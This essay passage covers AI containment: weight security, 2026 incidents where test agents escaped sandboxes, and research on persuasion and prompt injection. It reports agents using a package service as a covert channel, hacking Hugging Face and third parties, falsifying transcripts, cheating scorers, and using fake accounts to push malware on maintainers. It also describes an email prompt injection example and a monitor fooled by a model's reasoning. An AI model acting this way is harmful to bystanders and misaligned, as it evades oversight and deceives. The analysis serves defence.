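Developers rarely say which level they have reached. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that every policy it studied in 2024 promised stronger protection for weights as models became more dangerous, but such promises are little evidence of present security. Anthropic has been more specific. rud.is reports that the company's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that combine several previously unknown flaws.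 Anthropic says that no leading developer currently meets the standard needed to stop those attackers.

This would put Anthropic at about SL3, or slightly below it because of the insiders. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker similarly guessed that most leading developers were between SL2 and SL3 and that a few might have started on SL4. thezvi notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic recommends a higher standard for the industry, SL4, with protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive.

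Outsiders can't easily check how good the existing protections are. Anthropic's August report lists ten controls, including the data limit, two-person approval for access to weights, and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. But Anthropic removed its caveats about six of them from the public version and didn't say which six.

### Weights that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its model's weights deliberately gives up this layer of containment. Copies of the model run without contacting the developer, so the developer can't switch them off or count them. It can take down the download page or change the licence for later versions, but the files people already have will keep working. Releasing a safer version doesn't change the old one, and anyone who has the weights can train the model further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests.

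Someone who runs a downloaded model can still use a sandbox, a list of approved network destinations and a credential broker. The list can be shorter because a model on the user's own machine doesn't need to connect to an AI company. Files could leave Claude Cowork through that kind of connection. The user also doesn't have to trust an operator with private documents.

Users and third parties depend on defences at their own end, such as up-to-date software, bank spending limits and keys that expire quickly, to protect them from copies of a system that other people run.

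Downloadable models may not be far behind closed ones. The blogger at rud.is considers the freely available GLM 5.3 as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only by invitation. Fortune (2026) reported research by the security firm AISLE suggesting that openly available models could have detected several of the software flaws that Anthropic had used to show what Mythos Preview could do. This evidence is limited because AISLE did not just give the models an entire application to search, and finding the right place to look is a large part of the work. But if downloadable models are this close, restricting a closed model because of its hacking ability gives everyone else little extra time to repair their software.

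## The containment failures disclosed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI developers and testing companies disclosed that several models had reached the internet from test environments, and that most of them had then broken into other people's computers. The tests measured hacking ability, so developers had usually switched off the filters that stop customers from using a model for attacks. Containment was therefore the main safeguard, and it usually failed at the network access layer. The failures harmed third parties, mainly companies and account holders.

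### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The largest case involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and an internal research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work in teams.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the problem began during training in May. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. After a long search for another way, it tried unsuccessfully to make the internal package service fetch them. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through the service, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. OpenAI dates the incident from 8 July, when agents got out of the rebuilt service, although agents had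 already reached the internet in May.

On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later, the agents' activity overloaded the service. After a second alert on 5 July, investigators found that someone had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' logins, but restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The June responders had known about it, so part of the failure was in how the company passed on information, which a stronger sandbox would not have fixed.

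After escaping again, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might store material about their tasks. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran their own code on 41 of its production workers, which process datasets for the live site. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines. They copied four private code repositories and some internal data, and collected credentials for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging system.

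The agents also used the property of people with no connection to the test. The 14 keys they found in a public dataset belonged to individual Hugging Face users. They used a leaked login to access an account on a storage service that OpenAI does not name, and kept stolen credentials and attack tools there from 9 to 13 July. A customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had put an application online that required no login. Agents took full control of the application's container and used it as a base for reaching Hugging Face, although Modal says its own platform remained secure. They also downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from one user's account. In an update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had accessed four accounts on four other services, and had only read data in two of those accounts.

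Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. The agents last acted on 13 July, after the security team had cut off network access, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Three days later, Hugging Face attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company had found no tampering with public models or datasets, but was still checking whether the intruder had reached customers' data. It had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, The Decoder reports. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

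OpenAI discovered its part because agents had also attacked its own systems. An alert arrived at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets, such as keys and passwords, from an internal store, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files on the outside storage account. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, and this overlap connected the two cases.

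OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behavior, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had meant to isolate these agents from one another, but they used the message board as a covert channel, in Lampson's sense, and achieved things that none could have managed alone.

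Under both explanations of the attack on Hugging Face, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. OpenAI says they were looking for the answers to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers, and think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer.

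The outside researchers also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. The researchers' figures are rough because they had only six days on OpenAI's premises and relied heavily on AI tools they describe as often unreliable.

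### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own tests, and Anthropic published the first results on 30 July. Each case came from a capture-the-flag exercise built by the security company Irregular. In these exercises, a model has to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The internet connection was open by mistake, so the models did not have to break through any barrier to get online.

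In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In a longer assessment published in September, Anthropic reported that the model also downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the attacks probably harmed the company's users too.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. PyPI's security systems removed it within about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had run it. Ordinary programmers could have installed it during that hour, though Anthropic believes that all 15 systems belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to enter that company's live database.

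An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

The July search had missed some runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic found that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third parties' systems in January, after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious.

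The victims seem to have had little chance of finding out for themselves. Anthropic quickly reached two of the first three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

### Other models and other tests

Other developers had used Irregular's exercises too. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that one of its models had attacked a real website, again because a fictional target shared its name with a real address. Meta disclosed its own incident a day later, according to a letter to the company from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). In a statement quoted by The News, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given its model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in a third party's service. The model was Muse Spark 1.1. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, cites an unnamed source who said that the model also changed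 the victim's internal systems.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the later disclosures by OpenAI and Meta to the same fault that Anthropic had reported in July, and traces that fault to a single exercise. If so, the later disclosures are not evidence of further, independent failures. But one exercise cannot explain every case, because Anthropic says that each of its first three involved a different scenario. And the website's owner faced attacks by several different models because of a single mistake in the set-up.

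Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached the internet during a test by another firm, Frontier Security. It copied the test's answers from GitHub and read them, but hacked no one, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over whether the model's behaviour or the sandbox's configuration was at fault. Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to the Reuters report published by Asharq Al-Awsat as *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*.

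| Case | Layer that failed | Who was affected | Who noticed | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Network: an approved service relayed requests | Hugging Face, some of its users, a Modal customer and another account holder | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack after 12 days |
| Anthropic's first three cases | Network: connection left open | Three organisations and the owners of 14 other systems | Anthropic | Up to about three months |
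| Anthropic's fourth case | Network: connection left open | Third parties | Anthropic | About seven months |
| OpenAI and Meta models in Irregular's tests | Network: connection left open | A website's owner (OpenAI) and an unnamed company (Meta) | Irregular, in OpenAI's case | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Network: the sandbox left a route to GitHub | Nobody outside the test | Frontier Security | Found during testing |
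| UK AI Security Institute test | None: internet access was open on purpose | Owners of outside accounts and services | The institute | Three days to notice, about an hour to contain |

### Faulty tests, reckless models and rewarded cheating

In July, Anthropic described its cases as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models, misled by their prompts, seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming poor operational security and two alignment faults: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The September assessment said the company should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about what they believed.

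Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5 support the change of view. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without context. The copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised in about 1% of its steps that the results came from real systems.

The researchers also reran the model from the point just before it committed to uploading the package. When they added evidence that the internet was real, the model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the evidence. It stopped uploading the package by the original route only when told outright that the host was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of reruns.

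A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next step. After three more steps, the figure fell to 40%. A written limit can therefore become much less effective as a model keeps working, whereas a closed network connection does not.

These reruns used simulated responses and AI graders, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution. The reruns also weaken Anthropic's hopeful finding from July that its most recent model stopped when it realised its target was real, because in most reruns that model carried on. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that it was allowed to attack it.

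Anthropic had seen milder recklessness before. Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to running programs to search for users' credentials.

The tests themselves were partly to blame. Anthropic says its incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been offline as intended. At OpenAI, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

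Training can explain why the models cheated on such tasks. OpenAI reviewed the research model's earlier training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common as training went on. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

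Anthropic tested this explanation by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox, attacked third parties and tampered with its own rewards. The same model before this training did not misbehave as much, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models. Rewarded cheating can therefore produce this kind of behaviour, but the experiment cannot establish that it caused the real incidents. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning in Mythos 5, and such reasoning had not become more common during training. The evidence that training was to blame is therefore stronger at OpenAI, where the research model's record shows the behaviour growing.

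### Repairs at the two companies

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running, cut off outbound access from its research sandboxes and began requiring a small virtual machine for each one. It then removed the package service from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it moved the weights to restricted storage. Its new design puts one set of network limits around each sandbox and an independent set around the wider group of machines, so a single flaw should not open both.

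OpenAI also now expects staff to pause an activity after a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, more than five hours passed before staff began to stop the test. The new rule would probably have halted it in June. OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning to research tests. It says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

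Anthropic paused external hacking tests of unreleased models and moved its own high-risk tests to stronger isolation. It built a monitor that blocks escape attempts before the model can carry them out, ends the task and alerts a person. Testing partners must now keep access keys outside the sandbox and confirm that every task has a solution, which should remove one reason for a model to look outside the sandbox. Anthropic had already frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April, when it flagged over 10% of the environments for problems such as opportunities to cheat. After the incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several more weeks.

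When Anthropic tested its monitors against the incidents, the new blocking monitor reliably caught the behaviour. Another monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated.

Newer models behave better but still need containment. In a simulated version of a misconfigured exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

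People who use the commercial products probably face less risk of this behaviour than the tests suggest. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and software that accompany its products made attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5, a released model, would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But each company was testing its own safeguards, and neither result applies to someone who runs a downloaded model without them.

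### The objection to sealed tests

Irregular counters that some tests need controlled internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so a model tested without it may look less dangerous than it would be in a criminal's hands. A developer could then release the model with weaker safeguards than it needs.

The Hugging Face break-in gives this objection some support. OpenAI concluded from it that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems, and that its models could find new ways into such systems without seeing their source code. A properly sealed test would not have shown this so directly. But the break-in harmed Hugging Face and the Modal customer, who had never agreed to take part in a test.

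As a compromise, Anthropic will seal hacking tests by default. Where a test of an unreleased model needs the internet, the company will work out with the tester whether they can reliably detect and halt any run that goes out of bounds. That may be difficult because, as Irregular points out, hacking tests are full of legitimate steps that monitoring tools normally treat as attacks. Fewer than 1 in 10,000 of Irregular's advanced simulations turned harmful, and those usually went wrong only after hundreds of steps.

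## How a system can manipulate people through what it writes

A model in a sealed test environment can still influence the people who read what it writes. An assistant's owner can shorten its answers, delay them or restrict their form, but cutting them off completely would make the assistant useless.

Influence through text isn't always harmful. Suppose the travel assistant's owner is choosing between two flights. If the assistant points out that the earlier one leaves an extra hour for the connection, it persuades with a reason the owner can check and weigh. If it falsely reports that the cheap fare has sold out, it deceives, and the owner reasons soundly from a false belief. Manipulation in the narrower sense bypasses the owner's judgement, for example by flattery ("a traveller like you shouldn't fly economy") or by nagging until the owner gives in. A rough test is whether the owner would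 still be swayed after seeing how the influence worked, as they usually would be by a good reason but not by flattery.

In practice the three overlap. A reply can contain only true statements and still mislead through what it leaves out. The three are also hard to separate technically, because a filter can check where a message is going much more easily than whether it is honest.

### The AI-box experiment

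In Yudkowsky's role-play, one person plays an AI that wants to be released, and the other plays a gatekeeper who alone can let it out. They talk in a private chat for at least two hours.

Yudkowsky wrote down the full rules after the second game. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may resist by any means, including flat refusal. The AI player may lie, and decides the results of any test the gatekeeper runs on the imaginary AI, but can't offer real money or favours as bribes. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words doesn't count. The gatekeeper can't consult friends or a committee. Afterwards, the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more.

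Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July 2002, and promised Russell $10 and McFadzean $20 if they kept the AI contained. Both let it out. In the later essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, Yudkowsky reports three more games, against people who offered to pay thousands of dollars if the AI escaped. Yudkowsky won the first and lost the next two, winning three of the five games overall.

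This is very little evidence, and Yudkowsky calls it "strictly anecdotal". The same person played the AI every time, against volunteers. Because Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, nobody else can check whether the gatekeepers gave in to something that would work on a real operator or were partly playing along. He did this so that readers couldn't tell themselves they would have resisted. Money may have mattered too, since two of the three gatekeepers with thousands of dollars at stake held out. On the other hand, a gatekeeper only has to refuse a human being for two hours, while the operators of a real system might have to refuse it every working day. Tuxedage, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, also reported winning, and rewrote rules that seemed inadequate. At most, the games are evidence against the confident claim that nobody could be talked into letting an AI out.

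### The UK AI Security Institute incident

In July 2026, AI agents tried to deceive real people during a test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks as tests of hacking ability. It ran seven models 122 times in total, and each agent had to solve a challenge such as finding a protected piece of data. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, some of them aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 took its actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or about a fifth, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

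The worst sequence lasted more than a day. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the main steps from AISI's technical report. The agent searched GitHub and found a real open-source project that it seems to have mistaken for part of the exercise. It proposed a change containing malicious code, then researched the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It created a second account and used it to pose as another person and endorse the change. It also emailed both maintainers under invented names.

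Someone warned publicly that the change contained malware. The agent denied this and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It used its second account to say it had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, then used the first to thank the second for "the independent verification". *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the agent telling a maintainer, "I don’t think your warning is fair". The maintainer refused to accept the change. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code had opened it in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

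AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. AISI had not told them to leave outsiders alone, because such instructions had not seemed necessary for models with alignment training. Nobody was watching the runs live. On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour and then reviewed more than 212,000 messages, The Record reports.

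A faulty prompt explains some of the behaviour. In several runs, it led the agent to believe the task was impossible within the rules. But in other runs, the agent went beyond the rules even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task properly.

It is still unclear how well the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put the model into simulated copies of the test. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, though less prominently. A model's written statement that its targets are simulated is therefore poor evidence of what it believes, as Anthropic also concluded about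 its own incidents. What the agent understood makes little practical difference to the maintainer, because the false identities put pressure on a real person either way.

Experts quoted in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about what mattered most. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute objected to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation company Apollo Research, was more worried that agents from several developers kept choosing unauthorised routes, even though those developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's point explains how the agent got the opportunity, but it explains less well why the agent deceived a stranger when a legitimate solution was available.

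The technical limits let the agent's messages through, so preventing harm depended on the maintainer's judgement. AISI admits that in several cases the margin of safety was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) writes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

Anthropic (2026) describes a similar case outside testing. A maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on the maintainer to force them to change their mind. Maintainers can stop malicious code by reading it carefully, but this doesn't protect them from attacks on their reputation.

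### Persuasion in open conversation

One maintainer's refusal is weak evidence of how most people respond to an AI that argues with them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. In most groups of human persuaders, the best could win up to £1,000.

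The table gives the shift in opinion that each group achieved compared with the control group, and how much further the AI shifted it:

| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
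| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours researching them. For the coaching, they practised against the AI and looked at what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all groups, the number of claims closely tracked the shift in opinion, more so than the number of accurate claims did.

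Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The proportion of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied. Reasons help people judge only if they have a chance to check them, and few people can check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so this is persuasion by reasons only on the surface.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7 pence.

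When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, they could no longer detect an effect on a new decision about donating. This is reassuring for elections that are months away, but less so for a user whom an AI is asking for a password or a payment, because the effect only has to last until the user agrees.

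### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Participants in those experiments had a conversation on a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot slips its arguments into ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest used the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

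Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert argument shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift was statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the shift on the fuller three-question scale was barely detectable.

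The covert chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to steer people toward economics. Lack of exposure can't fully explain the small effect, because even among people who received the argument because of the instructions, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing mention probably influences people much less than a proper discussion. The sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words in a covert conversation, compared with 212 in an open one.

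The comparison may exaggerate the difference between the two methods, because Velez and colleagues measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, while for most people in the covert group the last mention was less recent. Among those who had an opening for the argument in the final 24 hours, the covert effect was 0.099, nearly three times the overall figure. Those people were not randomly selected, so that figure is only suggestive.

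Users rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, so a company that deployed such a chatbot could lose customers.

Politics may be an unusually hard subject for covert persuasion, because people seldom raise it with a chatbot. But whenever the travel assistant's owner asks it to recommend a hotel, a dishonest operator can favour hotels that pay it commission, without having to steer the conversation. The experiment can't show how much such recommendations would change what people buy, and it gives less reason to expect a small effect here than in politics.

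### Flattery and emotional dependence

Flattery makes people more willing to use a chatbot, whereas covert argument made them a little less willing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng and colleagues found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own, people who talked to a flattering AI became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher and were more willing to use it again.

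A developer that trains its models on users' ratings can reward flattery without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback.

The evidence on emotional dependence is harder to interpret. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week study of 981 people. Those who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use as well as resulted from it.

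*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas et al., 2025) gives a clearer case of manipulation, based on how popular companion apps reply when a user tries to say goodbye. More than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In controlled experiments, these tactics kept people in the conversation longer, mainly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment. This comes close to influence that bypasses judgement, since the user has already decided to leave.

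Trust can grow without any such tactics. In the study by Velez and colleagues, average trust in the chatbot rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale over the first four weeks, before the covert arguments began. The views of people who trusted it most then shifted somewhat more than others' did, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

### Restricting what a system can answer

Laws against manipulative AI may punish a company after a user has been manipulated, but users need protection while they are reading. One technical approach is to restrict the form of the system's answers, following Yampolskiy's idea of grading exchanges by how much information they pass.

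If a system gives n answers and picks each from k options, it can produce kⁿ different sequences, so its answers carry at most log₂(kⁿ) = n·log₂(k) bits of information. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Twenty of them carry at most 20 bits, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages.

| Form of the answers | Most information | Possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| 20 answers of yes or no | 20 bits | About 1 million |
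| 20 answers of yes, no or "don't know" | 31.7 bits | About 3.5 billion |
| 20 ratings from 1 to 10 | 66.4 bits | 100 billion billion |
| One reply of 294 words | About 14,000 bits | A number with over 4,000 digits |

The last row assumes six characters per word and eight bits per character. Characters in real English carry less information than that because they are partly predictable, so the practical figure is lower but still far above the others.

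The formula gives an upper limit only if k counts everything the system can vary. If the system can also choose between eight different response times, each answer can carry three extra bits, so 20 yes-or-no answers can carry 80 bits. Response time is a covert channel of the kind Lampson described. A program outside the system can close it by releasing every answer a fixed time after the question.

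Limiting the number of bits a system can output works well against leaks of long secrets. Leaking a 1,000-byte key takes 8,000 yes-or-no answers, although leaking a four-digit PIN takes only 14.

The same limit protects much less against influence, because the importance of an answer depends on what somebody does with it. The maintainer's decision at GitHub was one bit, accept or reject. If the maintainer had asked an AI reviewer whether the code was safe, a single false "yes" could have been enough to get it accepted. A system could also answer honestly 19 times, then use the trust it had earned to deceive the user on the twentieth. And one slanted bit sent to each of a million users can affect an election or a market.

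Short answers help limit the persuasive effect of sheer volume. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, holding the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect from nearly 14 points to just under 10, which still left it about as persuasive as the average coached debater.

Armstrong and O'Rorke tried to remove the motive to manipulate as well. In one of their designs, a random process sometimes hides the system's answer from everyone. The system earns its score only on those occasions, when the operators compare the hidden answer with what actually happened. An answer that nobody reads can't influence anyone, so the system scores best by predicting accurately, as if nobody will read its answer. The design works only for questions whose answers can be checked later, such as next month's rainfall. It also depends on the system pursuing its score, so it resembles alignment more than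 containment and wouldn't stop a hijacker or a dishonest operator.

### Personal data, disclosure and second opinions

Most people want more from an assistant than yes or no, so they need defences that work with ordinary text. One is to give the system less personal information and turn off its memory. This plausibly helps against tailored scams and emotional pressure, since an AI that doesn't know about a divorce can't exploit it. There is weaker evidence that it would help much against ordinary argument. Velez and colleagues let participants import a personal profile from the AI they already used, and the covert effect was still tiny. They also cite earlier research in which tailoring political messages to individuals had modest effects. The advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured came mainly from the number of claims, which doesn't depend on personal data. Clearing a chat history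 wouldn't have protected the maintainers at GitHub either, because the agent researched them on the internet.

Merely telling people that they are reading AI-written text protects them less than one might expect. Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research did not find that such labels made messages less persuasive. A warning about the AI's bias may work better. Velez and colleagues cite a 2026 finding by DiGiuseppe and Robison that chatbots persuade people less when those people think they are politically biased. By that logic, "this assistant earns commission from some hotels" should protect the owner better than "this text was written by AI". But both kinds of disclosure depend on an honest operator, and the agent at AISI presented itself as human.

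A second opinion helps only if it is independent. The agent at AISI faked one by using its second account to vouch for its first. Even a separate AI can go wrong if it relies on the first one's explanation, as Anthropic found when one of its monitors accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. A user can get a more independent check by showing the second AI the original material, such as the fare page or the code, without the first AI's argument. Using another company's model is also better, although Järviniemi and colleagues found similar faults in models from several providers, so both models could make the same mistake.

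Outsiders can check for bias across many conversations. Velez and colleagues suggest regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and looking for changes in its answers, because even covert persuasion has to appear in the text. Such an audit could catch a company that slants its chatbot's answers for everyone. It would probably miss an assistant that deceives a single owner about an airfare, but the owner can catch that by checking the airline's website.

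## How a user's accounts, money, data and computers are misused

An AI agent that holds its owner's passwords can do harm without persuading anyone. An outsider who directs the agent can use it to send mail, spend money and open files. The agent can also misuse this access without an outsider, by going too far in carrying out the owner's task or by taking over computers and accounts for a task of its own.

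### The confused deputy

The programmer Norm Hardy described the underlying problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers, offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns written code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same folder. Customers could choose where the compiler saved its debugging notes, and one of them chose the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

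The customer had no right to change that file, but the program did. A confused deputy is a program that holds legitimate authority and mistakenly uses it for someone who lacks it. Meeting Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor doesn't prevent this. Even if the check at Tymshare had been tamper-proof, always on and small enough to verify, the records would still have been lost, because the check covered only what the program was allowed to do, not whose request the program was carrying out.

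An AI assistant is much easier to confuse than a compiler. A language model receives its owner's request and the contents of an email as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably separates instructions from material to be read. An attacker can exploit this by putting instructions in the email, which is called prompt injection and makes the assistant a confused deputy. Suppose the owner asks for a summary of the day's mail, and a message that looks like a hotel confirmation contains a line asking the assistant to send a copy of the owner's passport. If the assistant treats that line as part of its task, it finds the scan and sends it, and the owner sees only an ordinary summary.

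### Private data, untrusted text and a way out

Willison, the software developer, coined the name "lethal trifecta" in 2025 for an agent's combination of access to private data, exposure to text from strangers and the ability to send data out. Stealing data through injected instructions requires all three. An assistant that reads strangers' web pages but has no private data can't leak any. If it holds a passport scan but reads only what its owner writes, outsiders can't inject instructions. If it can't send data out, an injection may succeed, but the attacker won't receive the data.

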